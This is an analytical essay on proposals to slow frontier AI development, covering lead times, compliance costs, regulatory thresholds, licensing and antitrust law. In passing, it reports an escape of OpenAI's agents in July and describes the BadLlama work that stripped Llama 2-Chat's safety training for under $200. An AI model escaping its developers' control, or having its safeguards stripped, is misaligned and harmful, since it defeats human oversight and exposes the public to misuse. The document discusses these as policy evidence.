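Suppose the leaders must wait and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, does not. If each day of waiting delays the leaders by a full day, a 90-day wait would cut their lead over Moonshot from 93 days to 3, and a 60-day wait would cut it to 33. The wait would recur with each new model, so Moonshot would be ahead after the second 60-day wait. Amazon's Ergo would still be 87 days behind after one 90-day wait.

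The delay would be smaller than that, because research would continue with the previous model. The AI Futures Project estimated the total effect of a 60-to-90-day wait that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Lifland gives a median delay of about 2 months before AI can do all AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work. If Moonshot kept its present pace, the leaders would still be about a month ahead at the first milestone but would probably have fallen behind by the second. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a three-month lead could disappear even though each wait delays progress by far less than its full length.

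Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much less risky for its position. Lifland expects it to delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, which would leave a company with a 93-day lead more than two months ahead. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training has an effect of only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Some critics therefore think Anthropic could do far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to a critical level. Even if each wait caused a full 14-day delay, the six would add only 84 days.

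The calculation also assumes that followers make progress independently. If Moonshot depends on copying the leaders' methods or learning from their models' answers, slowing the leaders will slow Moonshot too. But the wait wouldn't apply to customers, so a foreign developer with access to a new model could use it for research before the company that built it could. Many AI companies forbid customers to use their products to build competing models, but they can't always tell who is doing so.

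### If everyone waits

If every developer loses the same amount of time, Kimi stays 93 days behind and the ranking doesn't change. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares a lull in AI releases to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. The cars behind usually close up on the leader while keeping their places. Equal waits could likewise set some developers back more than others. A company whose newest model does much of its research loses more by setting that model aside than a company that relies mainly on human researchers.

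The proposal may also exempt followers, depending on what a new model is compared with. Lifland quotes Amodei's text, which applies to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" and would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. If the comparison is with the same company's previous model, Moonshot would have to wait too, provided the law applied to it. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has released, a follower that only matches earlier leading models would never have to wait. Anthropic's own 14-day pledge covers only models that advance the frontier, which suggests the second reading. On that reading, an industry-wide rule would in practice slow only the leaders.

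Even a delay that applies equally to every company might favour large ones, which can use the time to improve their products and sign long contracts with existing customers. Compliance costs add to this advantage.

### If officials cap capability

The capability threshold in Amodei's plan would affect followers differently. If no developer may exceed a given level, the leaders would reach it and stop. By Raschka's measure, Kimi would reach it 93 days later. Waiting periods would make little difference by then, because no developer could use the extra research to release a stronger model.

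Trailing developers have caught up with a leader's existing models before. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined results from four tests for each period and scaled them so that the best result was 100. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models didn't close that gap until July 2024. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

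A cap would make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people pay for the best closed models because these keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply. Under a cap, the leaders could no longer avoid these falling prices by moving on to harder tasks.

Prices in October 2026 give some idea of the competitive pressure. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $10 per million output tokens (pieces of words), half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Kimi scored 55 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Opus 5.5 scored 58. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, so cheap competition doesn't come only from open-weight models.

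How far prices fall depends on how easily customers can switch. The analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to earn high profits by tightly integrating their models with a "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Thompson has since become less sure. Building a harness proved difficult but possible, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said its harness could switch between models from several companies, including open-weight ones. A customer with such a harness can change models without rebuilding everything around the model.

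Followers might not catch up if the cap rises for companies that can prove their models are safe. The leaders have the largest safety teams, so they might satisfy officials first and move ahead again. Developers outside the cap's reach, such as Moonshot, could catch up with the leaders at the cap and then pass them.

### Leads that shrink on their own

Leads may narrow even without a cap. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that companies with small budgets will eventually build models almost as good as the leaders'. They start from an established relation between computing power C and a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text:

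L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each extra unit of computing power lowers a model's loss by less than the one before. One analysis compares a leader with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes. Each year, better chips multiply what both developers get from a dollar by 1.4, and better training methods multiply it by a further 2.8. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Its advantage grows at first, peaks after about 3.3 years, and then shrinks as each increase in spending brings less improvement. After ten years, the advantage is less than half its peak.

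In the model, the effect of a slowdown also depends on what it slows. If officials limited the growth in the leader's spending to a doubling each year, its greatest advantage would be about 37 percent smaller. If they instead slowed only the improvement in training methods, from 2.8-fold to about 1.7-fold a year, that advantage would be about 37 percent larger and come more than a year later, because the meek developer depends on better methods to make up for its small budget. The waiting period would mainly slow research, so on this model a version that applied to everyone could help the companies that spend most.

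There are good reasons to treat the model cautiously. The paper that presents it leaves open whether it applies to AI trained on its own output or by trial and error, which can learn skills that human text doesn't contain. The paper's evidence from real AI systems is mixed. Models that are cheap to run have drawn closer to the best ones, but models of a fixed size have kept the same distance or fallen further behind. The gap on the 17 tests in *How far behind are open models?* was smallest in January 2025, so it hasn't kept shrinking. A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal in a task with many steps, where one mistake spoils the result.

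### The least cautious and the best established

A slowdown that binds only careful developers could let careless ones catch up. This worry follows from the reason Anthropic gives for building AI. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Its June 2026 call for a way to slow down globally therefore required that all the leading labs take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

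The race model makes this worry precise. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team and e is the enmity between teams, so a larger lead allows more caution. A wait that binds only the leader shrinks Δ, which leaves the leader less room for precautions once the wait ends. If the leader falls behind, the outcome depends on how careful the new leader is.

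The argument requires the leading companies to be more careful than those behind them, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July shows that a leading company can make serious mistakes. It also requires the follower to do something the leaders haven't already done. If Moonshot merely matches a model that Anthropic has been selling for three months, the main danger is that anyone can modify Moonshot's version and remove its safeguards. A new risk of losing control arises when Moonshot builds a more capable model than the leaders have built.

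A lab can also use its lead to test whether rivals will cooperate. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single lab that would end if others didn't follow. The lab would set its own definition of the pause and move staff to safety research and products. With a 93-day lead, it could stop for 60 days and resume while still about a month ahead. Irving also argues that companies would not find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which companies rarely do.

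Critics of the leading labs fear that a slowdown would instead protect the lead those labs already have. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned and that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. As evidence, Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering.

The same rule is unlikely both to let Moonshot overtake Anthropic and to keep Moonshot permanently behind. A slowdown that binds only the leaders raises the worry that careless followers will catch up, while one that binds everybody raises the worry that the leaders will become entrenched. Both worries could still apply to a single law if it covered American start-ups but not Chinese developers, because the start-ups would be stuck behind the leaders while Moonshot gained on all of them.

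### Whether a slowdown suits the labs' finances

Thompson thinks the labs' concern about safety is sincere, but that slowing down would also solve several business problems caused by how quickly models are improving, because the labs would have more time to deal with them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best way to win customers.

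A lab could gain from a slowdown by selling each model for longer. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $400 million a month after running costs, until customers move to its successor. The lab makes $400 million in profit if the successor arrives after six months, and $1.2 billion if it arrives after eight. The waiting period alone would add much less profit, because it would delay each new model only slightly. A strict capability threshold could add more, as long as cheaper rivals didn't take the lab's customers first.

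Investors didn't seem worried when Anthropic announced a 14-day wait and a delay to its next model. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the price had fallen sharply the week before and the announcement committed Anthropic to very little. Investors might react differently to a 90-day wait that Moonshot could ignore while selling a similar model at half the price.

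## How compliance costs can protect large firms, and how thresholds try to prevent it

A slowdown can favour established companies even when it delays every developer equally, because complying with it costs money. A company has to test its models, pay auditors and write safety reports, and much of this expense is a fixed cost, which stays the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Critics of regulation fear that fixed costs lead to entrenchment, in which incumbents (established firms) gain a lasting advantage because rivals find it harder to enter the market or grow.

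### One bill for firms of different sizes

When a law costs every firm the same amount to comply with, it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose compliance costs $10 million. That is 0.02 percent of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, and half for one that brings in $20 million. The large company can easily absorb the expense, while the small one may have to close unless investors cover it.

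Published estimates of compliance costs for actual AI laws are far below $10 million. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell "high-risk" products, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company checks its own products. In a study for the European Commission on what became the Act, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be 10 to 17 percent of annual revenue for a firm with €2 million in revenue and less than a thousandth of one percent for a firm with €50 billion.

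A law on frontier models may require even less paperwork. For *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. At $150 an hour, the upper estimate is about $420,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. Language models' estimates are weak evidence about legal costs, but these would have to be too low by a very large factor for compliance to be a serious burden on a company of that size.

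Amodei's November plan would cost more because it adds outside tests, audits and embedded evaluators to the paperwork. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would slow a developer's research but not add fees, so objections to the plan's cost should target the testing and auditing rules.

### How a firm can profit from a costly rule

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can help an industry's existing firms more by restricting entry than by paying them a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that soon compete the gains away.

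Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, because heavier trucks could take more of their freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with more farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, as did states with longer average rail journeys, where trucks threatened the railways less. The pattern fits a contest between interest groups better than a concern for road surfaces alone, although states with better roads also had higher limits. In 1976, Sam Peltzman extended the theory to politicians who also need consumers' votes and so seldom give an industry everything it wants.

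Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a company would support a rule that raises its own costs, which Stigler's theory doesn't explain. A dominant firm can gain from a cost that every firm bears if that cost raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each AI subscription for small sellers but only 10 cents for the largest one, and the price rises by 60 cents. The largest seller earns 50 cents more on every subscription it keeps. Oliver Williamson had described a similar case in 1968. Operators of large, mechanised American coal mines had reason to accept high industry-wide wages, because small mines employed more people per ton of coal and so their costs rose more.

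A fixed compliance cost affects prices less directly than a wage does, because it doesn't make each extra subscription more expensive to supply. It raises prices only if it drives some sellers out or keeps new ones away. The leading AI labs would also gain little if their cheapest rivals escaped the cost. Moonshot already undercuts Anthropic, and an American law that didn't apply to Moonshot would leave that pressure on prices in place. The argument that a rule might protect large firms by raising their rivals' costs is therefore more convincing for American challengers than for Chinese ones.

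In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) concludes from this tradition that laws written for a particular new technology tend to entrench incumbents, because the largest companies have the most to gain from shaping them. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, which already lets courts punish fraud and award damages for harm. The advantage is that a start-up pays nothing until something goes wrong. The argument is persuasive for chatbots that defame people but much weaker for loss of control, because a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

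### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

Economists have measured what happened after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. The law restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, and it covers both small and large firms.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as placing advertisements and measuring traffic, before and after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors when they served visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than the biggest ones, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

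Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the largest takes 10 percentage points from the smallest, the score rises 21 percent, to 4,600. An increase of 17 percent is therefore noticeable but doesn't amount to a monopoly. In the vendor market as a whole, the increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely.

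The effect on phone apps was more drastic. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers decide to enter the market and how consumers choose apps, they estimate that the law reduces both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run. The loss is so large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never released would have been hits. Because the law covered nearly every app on sale in Europe, the study mainly compares apps before and after it took effect, and other changes in the store may explain some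 of the exits.

These results apply more readily to broad AI laws than to laws on frontier models. Many app developers earn almost nothing, so even a small legal expense can make them give up, but training a frontier model requires a far larger budget. The results are more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk products, because those rules cover small software firms.

The websites in the study by Johnson and colleagues dropped small vendors to reduce their own legal risk, regardless of what compliance had cost those vendors. The same mechanism could affect frontier AI developers. A hospital, for example, might prefer an AI supplier that has passed a government audit. An exempt start-up would save the cost of the audit but might lose the customer, so some start-ups would probably volunteer for audits that they didn't have to undergo.

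### The cost objection to the November plan

At the end of November 2026, David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because of the costs it would impose. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks wrote that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He added that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are making.

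The remark about custom models extends the usual argument about firm size. A test costs roughly the same for each model, so the burden also depends on how many models a firm sells. If every model needs a $250,000 test, a lab that earns $20 billion from one model family pays about 0.001% of its revenue. A software firm with 40 custom models, each earning $500,000 a year, pays $10 million out of $20 million. That firm might make one model for dentists and another for insurance claims, and few of its models could plausibly help anyone build a weapon.

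Amodei answers that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the software firm would pay nothing. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply from AI safety advocates, who have long warned that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The two answers are hard to combine, because if small models are dangerous enough to justify a wider law, exempting them leaves a gap. Lawmakers have tried several ways of setting the threshold.

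### What a threshold changes

A threshold is a level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. It helps small firms partly by delaying their compliance costs. Suppose investors can spend $5 million on an idea that has a one-in-ten chance of earning $80 million. The attempt returns $8 million on average, a gain of $3 million. If compliance costs $10 million before launch, the attempt loses $7 million on average, and nobody will fund it. If the company pays the $10 million only after it succeeds, the average compliance cost is $1 million, and the attempt still gains $2 million on average.

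California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines two thresholds. Frontier developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting companies under the same ownership, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

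The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both state laws place duties only on developers, whereas California's earlier SB 1047 would also have bound auditors and the companies that rent out computing power. A June 2026 draft for Congress used the same $500 million figure, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its main duties also resembled those in the state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

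The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 divided developers more finely. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, with each higher tier adding to the duties of the one below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must follow a published safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year and report catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally.
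- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion over three years. They must hire a licensed outside organisation that can examine their unredacted records at any time.

Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not on start-ups. The bill's tiers largely match that description. The audit requirement would apply only after a company had spent $1 billion, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue would be very unlikely to pay for an audit.

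The cost would be a larger burden for a company that has just reached the middle tier. If the audit and the other duties cost $10 million a year, they would take 20 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 million. But revenue is a misleading measure for a company funded mainly by investors. If the company spends $1 billion over three years, $10 million is only about 3 percent of its average annual spending. The need for computing power is a much higher barrier to entering the frontier than an audit is.

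Fines may matter more than audits. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns that in about ten minutes, while one with $50 million needs about a week. Because this is a maximum, officials could seek less from a smaller company, which would make the threat more even.

### Which developers each test covers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies, regardless of any single model's properties. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They chose this approach partly with small firms in mind, because a high spending threshold exempts start-ups and reduces the pressure towards market concentration.

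The hypothetical developers below show how the tests differ. Spending figures are totals for three years, divided evenly between them.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | $1 billion yearly spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: 5 × 10^26 operations, $30 billion revenue, $40 billion spending | All duties | Top tier | Covered |
| Lab with nothing to sell: 3 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $4.5 billion spending | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
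| Growing challenger: 2 × 10^26 operations, $80 million revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Lighter duties | Middle tier | Not covered |
| Efficient developer: 3 × 10^24 operations, $200 million revenue, $300 million spending | None | None | Not covered |

A lab with nothing to sell is the most worrying case for safety. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, said it would release no product before superintelligence. If lawmakers attached the waiting period to SB 53's revenue test, a lab like this would be exempt and could immediately use each new model to develop the next, even though internal research is all it does. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply but is a poor measure of how dangerous its research is, so the waiting period would need a test based on spending or computing power.

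A smaller flaw of spending tests is that they can discourage security work. The bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a developer that had spent $970 million on training would enter the middle tier by spending $40 million on security. Few companies would weaken their security for that reason alone, but excluding those costs would remove the incentive.

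Any sharp threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. France imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. An AI company whose revenue triples every year will probably not limit its growth to avoid an audit. Stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations would be much easier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to do so.

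Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would replace the sharp line with a sliding scale borrowed from banking, where regulators demand more from banks whose failure would do more damage. Mehta multiplies three numbers for each model a lab uses internally:

compute at risk = C × A × R

The score multiplies the computing power used in training (C) by two ratings from 0 to 1: how independently the model can act (A) and how many other systems and people it can affect (R). A model trained with 10^26 operations that rates 0.8 for independence and 0.1 for reach scores 8 × 10^24. A higher score requires more testing and tighter controls, so a company gains little by staying just under a particular number. But officials would have to estimate A and R, and a large lab could afford more experts to dispute those estimates than a small one.

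### When computing gets cheaper

A fixed computing threshold covers more developers each year because computing gets cheaper. For this reason, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, also set a minimum training cost. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power.

Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today. If better chips give developers 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues used, the same run would cost about $19 million after five years and $3.5 million after ten. Moderately successful start-ups and some universities could then meet the definition of a frontier developer.

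Better training methods have the opposite effect. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, they make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year. After two years, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, for roughly $6.5 million, and a threshold of 10^26 would not apply. A computing threshold can therefore cover more companies whose models no longer stand out while missing efficient developers whose models it would have covered two years earlier.

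DeepSeek V3 scored almost as well as GPT-4o in SemiAnalysis's comparison, though its training used an estimated one-thirtieth of the computation needed to reach the American threshold. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A common estimate of training computation, six times the product of these two numbers, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is also below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

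Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities depend less and less on its original training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on hard problems when it has more time to work on each answer. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used too little computing power in training for SB 1047 to cover it. Counting the operations used in training is also becoming harder. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from the middle. The law has to specify whether that work counts, and states could set different rules.

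A test based on company spending avoids most of these questions. Accountants already know how to measure spending, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at only five to ten. The test also covers dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages security systems or a group of small models working together. But it doesn't cover a capable model from a company that spends little.

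The power to update a threshold may only allow officials to raise it. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes a power to increase the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by rule. Officials could therefore exempt developers that no longer posed unusual risks, but they would need a new law to cover an efficient developer below the threshold. This protects small firms from a gradual expansion of the law but makes the law less effective for safety.

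### Small and modified models

Businesses that adapt an existing model usually need very little computing power. By the same estimate as before, a bank that retrains a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own documents needs about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. SB 53 covers only developers that have themselves used enough computing power to meet the threshold, so the bank has no duties under it, even though its revenue is far above $500 million. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Nearly all the custom models that worry Sacks would be exempt under either rule.

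Removing a model's safeguards takes just as little effort. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. No threshold based on computing power can separate this from the bank's project, because the two differ in purpose. A law covering both would apply to a huge number of harmless businesses, and people who remove safeguards to commit crimes would ignore it.

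Lawmakers have tried to cover the larger modifications. SB 1047 would have treated a modified frontier model as a new covered model if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, included models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's answers. This rule covers a rival that cheaply copies a frontier model's abilities, but many start-ups can afford to spend $5 million, so it also brings back some of the compliance costs for smaller firms.

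For open-weight models, rules are better aimed at the original developer than at the people who adapt the model. The developer can test the model before release on the assumption that somebody will remove the safeguards, and it pays for the test only once, however many businesses adapt the model later. This approach still doesn't cover original developers below the threshold. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar limit. In the text published by Counsel Stack, it covers the risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, so the same disaster caused by a smaller model would fall outside it.

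The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would also apply only to models above the computing threshold. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of such a model if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue.

How much an exemption for small developers reduces safety depends on how quickly they catch up. If a leading developer must spend 90 days testing a model's ability to attack computer networks, and an exempt developer reproduces that ability 93 days after the leader built it, the public gains about three months to repair software, but no permanent protection. This delay is useful against harms that defenders can fix quickly, but much less useful against biological weapons.

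Exempting developers below a threshold is less risky when the concern is loss of control rather than misuse, at least while the most capable systems need enormous budgets. A bank's custom chatbot, for example, is unlikely to take over its own development. A high threshold therefore suits the waiting period better than it suits rules against misuse, because the waiting period concerns the few companies whose models can do a large share of AI research.

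### Licences and drug-style approval

A licence differs from a fixed cost because the government can refuse one even to a company that can afford it, and the company may not operate until the government agrees. In 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, opposed licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The commission oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Wheeler's experience, licences enriched the companies that held them and shut out everyone else, and the holders gradually persuaded the government to weaken their obligations. He also doubted that licences could control AI, since anyone can download an open model, and compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio.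 He would instead set standards for everyone and create an agency to enforce them.

Radio licences have to be limited because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, but a government could license every AI developer that passed its tests. Whether licensing restricts competition in AI depends mostly on how expensive and predictable those tests are.

Medicines offer a closer comparison. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, a system they call approval regulation. A company must test its drug in ways the regulator accepts, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the drug can be sold. They find that the required experiments are the main expense and that the decision itself costs comparatively little. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug supported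 by clinical data, but waives the fee for a small company's first application. By their account, waiving such a fee leaves most of the barrier in place.

The history of drug regulation supports the worry about small firms. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that FDA rules had greatly reduced research productivity at smaller American drug companies. Larger companies also became somewhat less productive, but they gained sales because they faced less competition. This is better evidence for entrenchment than the GDPR studies, because the FDA can keep a product off the market. Thomas compared firms, so the study doesn't show how much patients gained from safer drugs.

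Approval may also favour companies that apply often. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company with many future products has a strong reason to behave well, since a good reputation can make approval more likely and faster. This incentive is good for safety, but a newcomer has no reputation to draw on. They add that approval regulation may work better when an industry has few firms, because officials can keep track of them. A regulator could therefore come to prefer a concentrated industry even if no company had captured it.

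The FDA's methods may not transfer easily to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, and doctors know many of the ways it can hurt people, such as damaging the liver. But an AI model changes with the software around it, and nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong. When a regulator can't say in advance what a company must prove, the company can't predict the cost, and investors may avoid the firms least able to survive a long dispute.

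The bills before Congress differ in how much control they would give the government over AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. An earlier proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release for any developer above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

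In its simplest form, the waiting-period proposal is much less restrictive than a licence, because a developer waits 60 to 90 days and then proceeds without needing anyone's approval. But Amodei would let an agency extend the wait substantially. If the agency could extend it until a developer had answered every question, the developer would in effect need a licence to use the model in research, and a company with a good reputation might get through sooner. A maximum length, or a duty to publish reasons for each extension, would keep the wait from becoming a licence.

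Who pays for the tests also affects competition. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites an estimate that fees from drug companies fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, and warns that this gives the industry leverage over its regulator. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to assess developers, and under the July version of FRONTIER, very large developers would hire them. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would send government evaluators into the companies instead. If taxpayers covered the evaluators' salaries, a smaller developer would avoid much of the fixed cost. But it might still wait longer than its rivals if the government had too few evaluators and sent them first to the companies with the most capable models.

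## Agreements between rival labs to slow down, and antitrust law

Frontier developers could agree to slow down together without a licensing law, and start-ups outside the agreement would have nothing to pay. But the agreement might violate antitrust law. If two makers of coding assistants agree to test each new model for eight weeks instead of one, the extra testing makes the agreement a safety measure. It is also a restraint of trade, because the two rivals have stopped competing on how quickly they release models.

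Both descriptions are accurate, so a court wouldn't have to choose between them. It would mainly ask how the agreement affects competition, and good intentions alone wouldn't protect the companies from liability.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts. A farmer who promises a whole harvest to one mill, for example, can't sell it to another. So in 1911 the Supreme Court limited the ban to unreasonable restraints.

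Judges decide what is unreasonable in two main ways. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output automatically, or "per se". The companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good.

Judges weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or delaying better products. The defendants can then try to show that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could offer alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

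If a court applied the per se rule to the makers of coding assistants, it wouldn't matter how many faults the extra testing had found. Under the rule of reason, the makers could argue that customers want a better-tested product, and the plaintiff could reply that the companies should have shared their tests and left each one free to choose its own release date.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit collect three times their losses. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and an illegal slowdown makes each subscription worth $1 a month less. After a year, subscribers would have lost $240 million, and the companies would owe them $720 million. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also sue. A promise from one administration not to prosecute therefore gives a lab only limited protection.

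A company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't violate Section 1, however much its customers lose, because it hasn't made an agreement with a rival. Anthropic's 14-day wait is therefore legal under Section 1 as long as the company decided on it alone.

### Whether a joint pause restricts output

If two steelmakers agree to shut their mills for a month, steel becomes scarcer and more expensive. A joint pause by AI labs is similar because rivals agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, concludes that a court could treat such a pause as a restriction of output and condemn it per se, meaning without weighing its actual effects or justifications.

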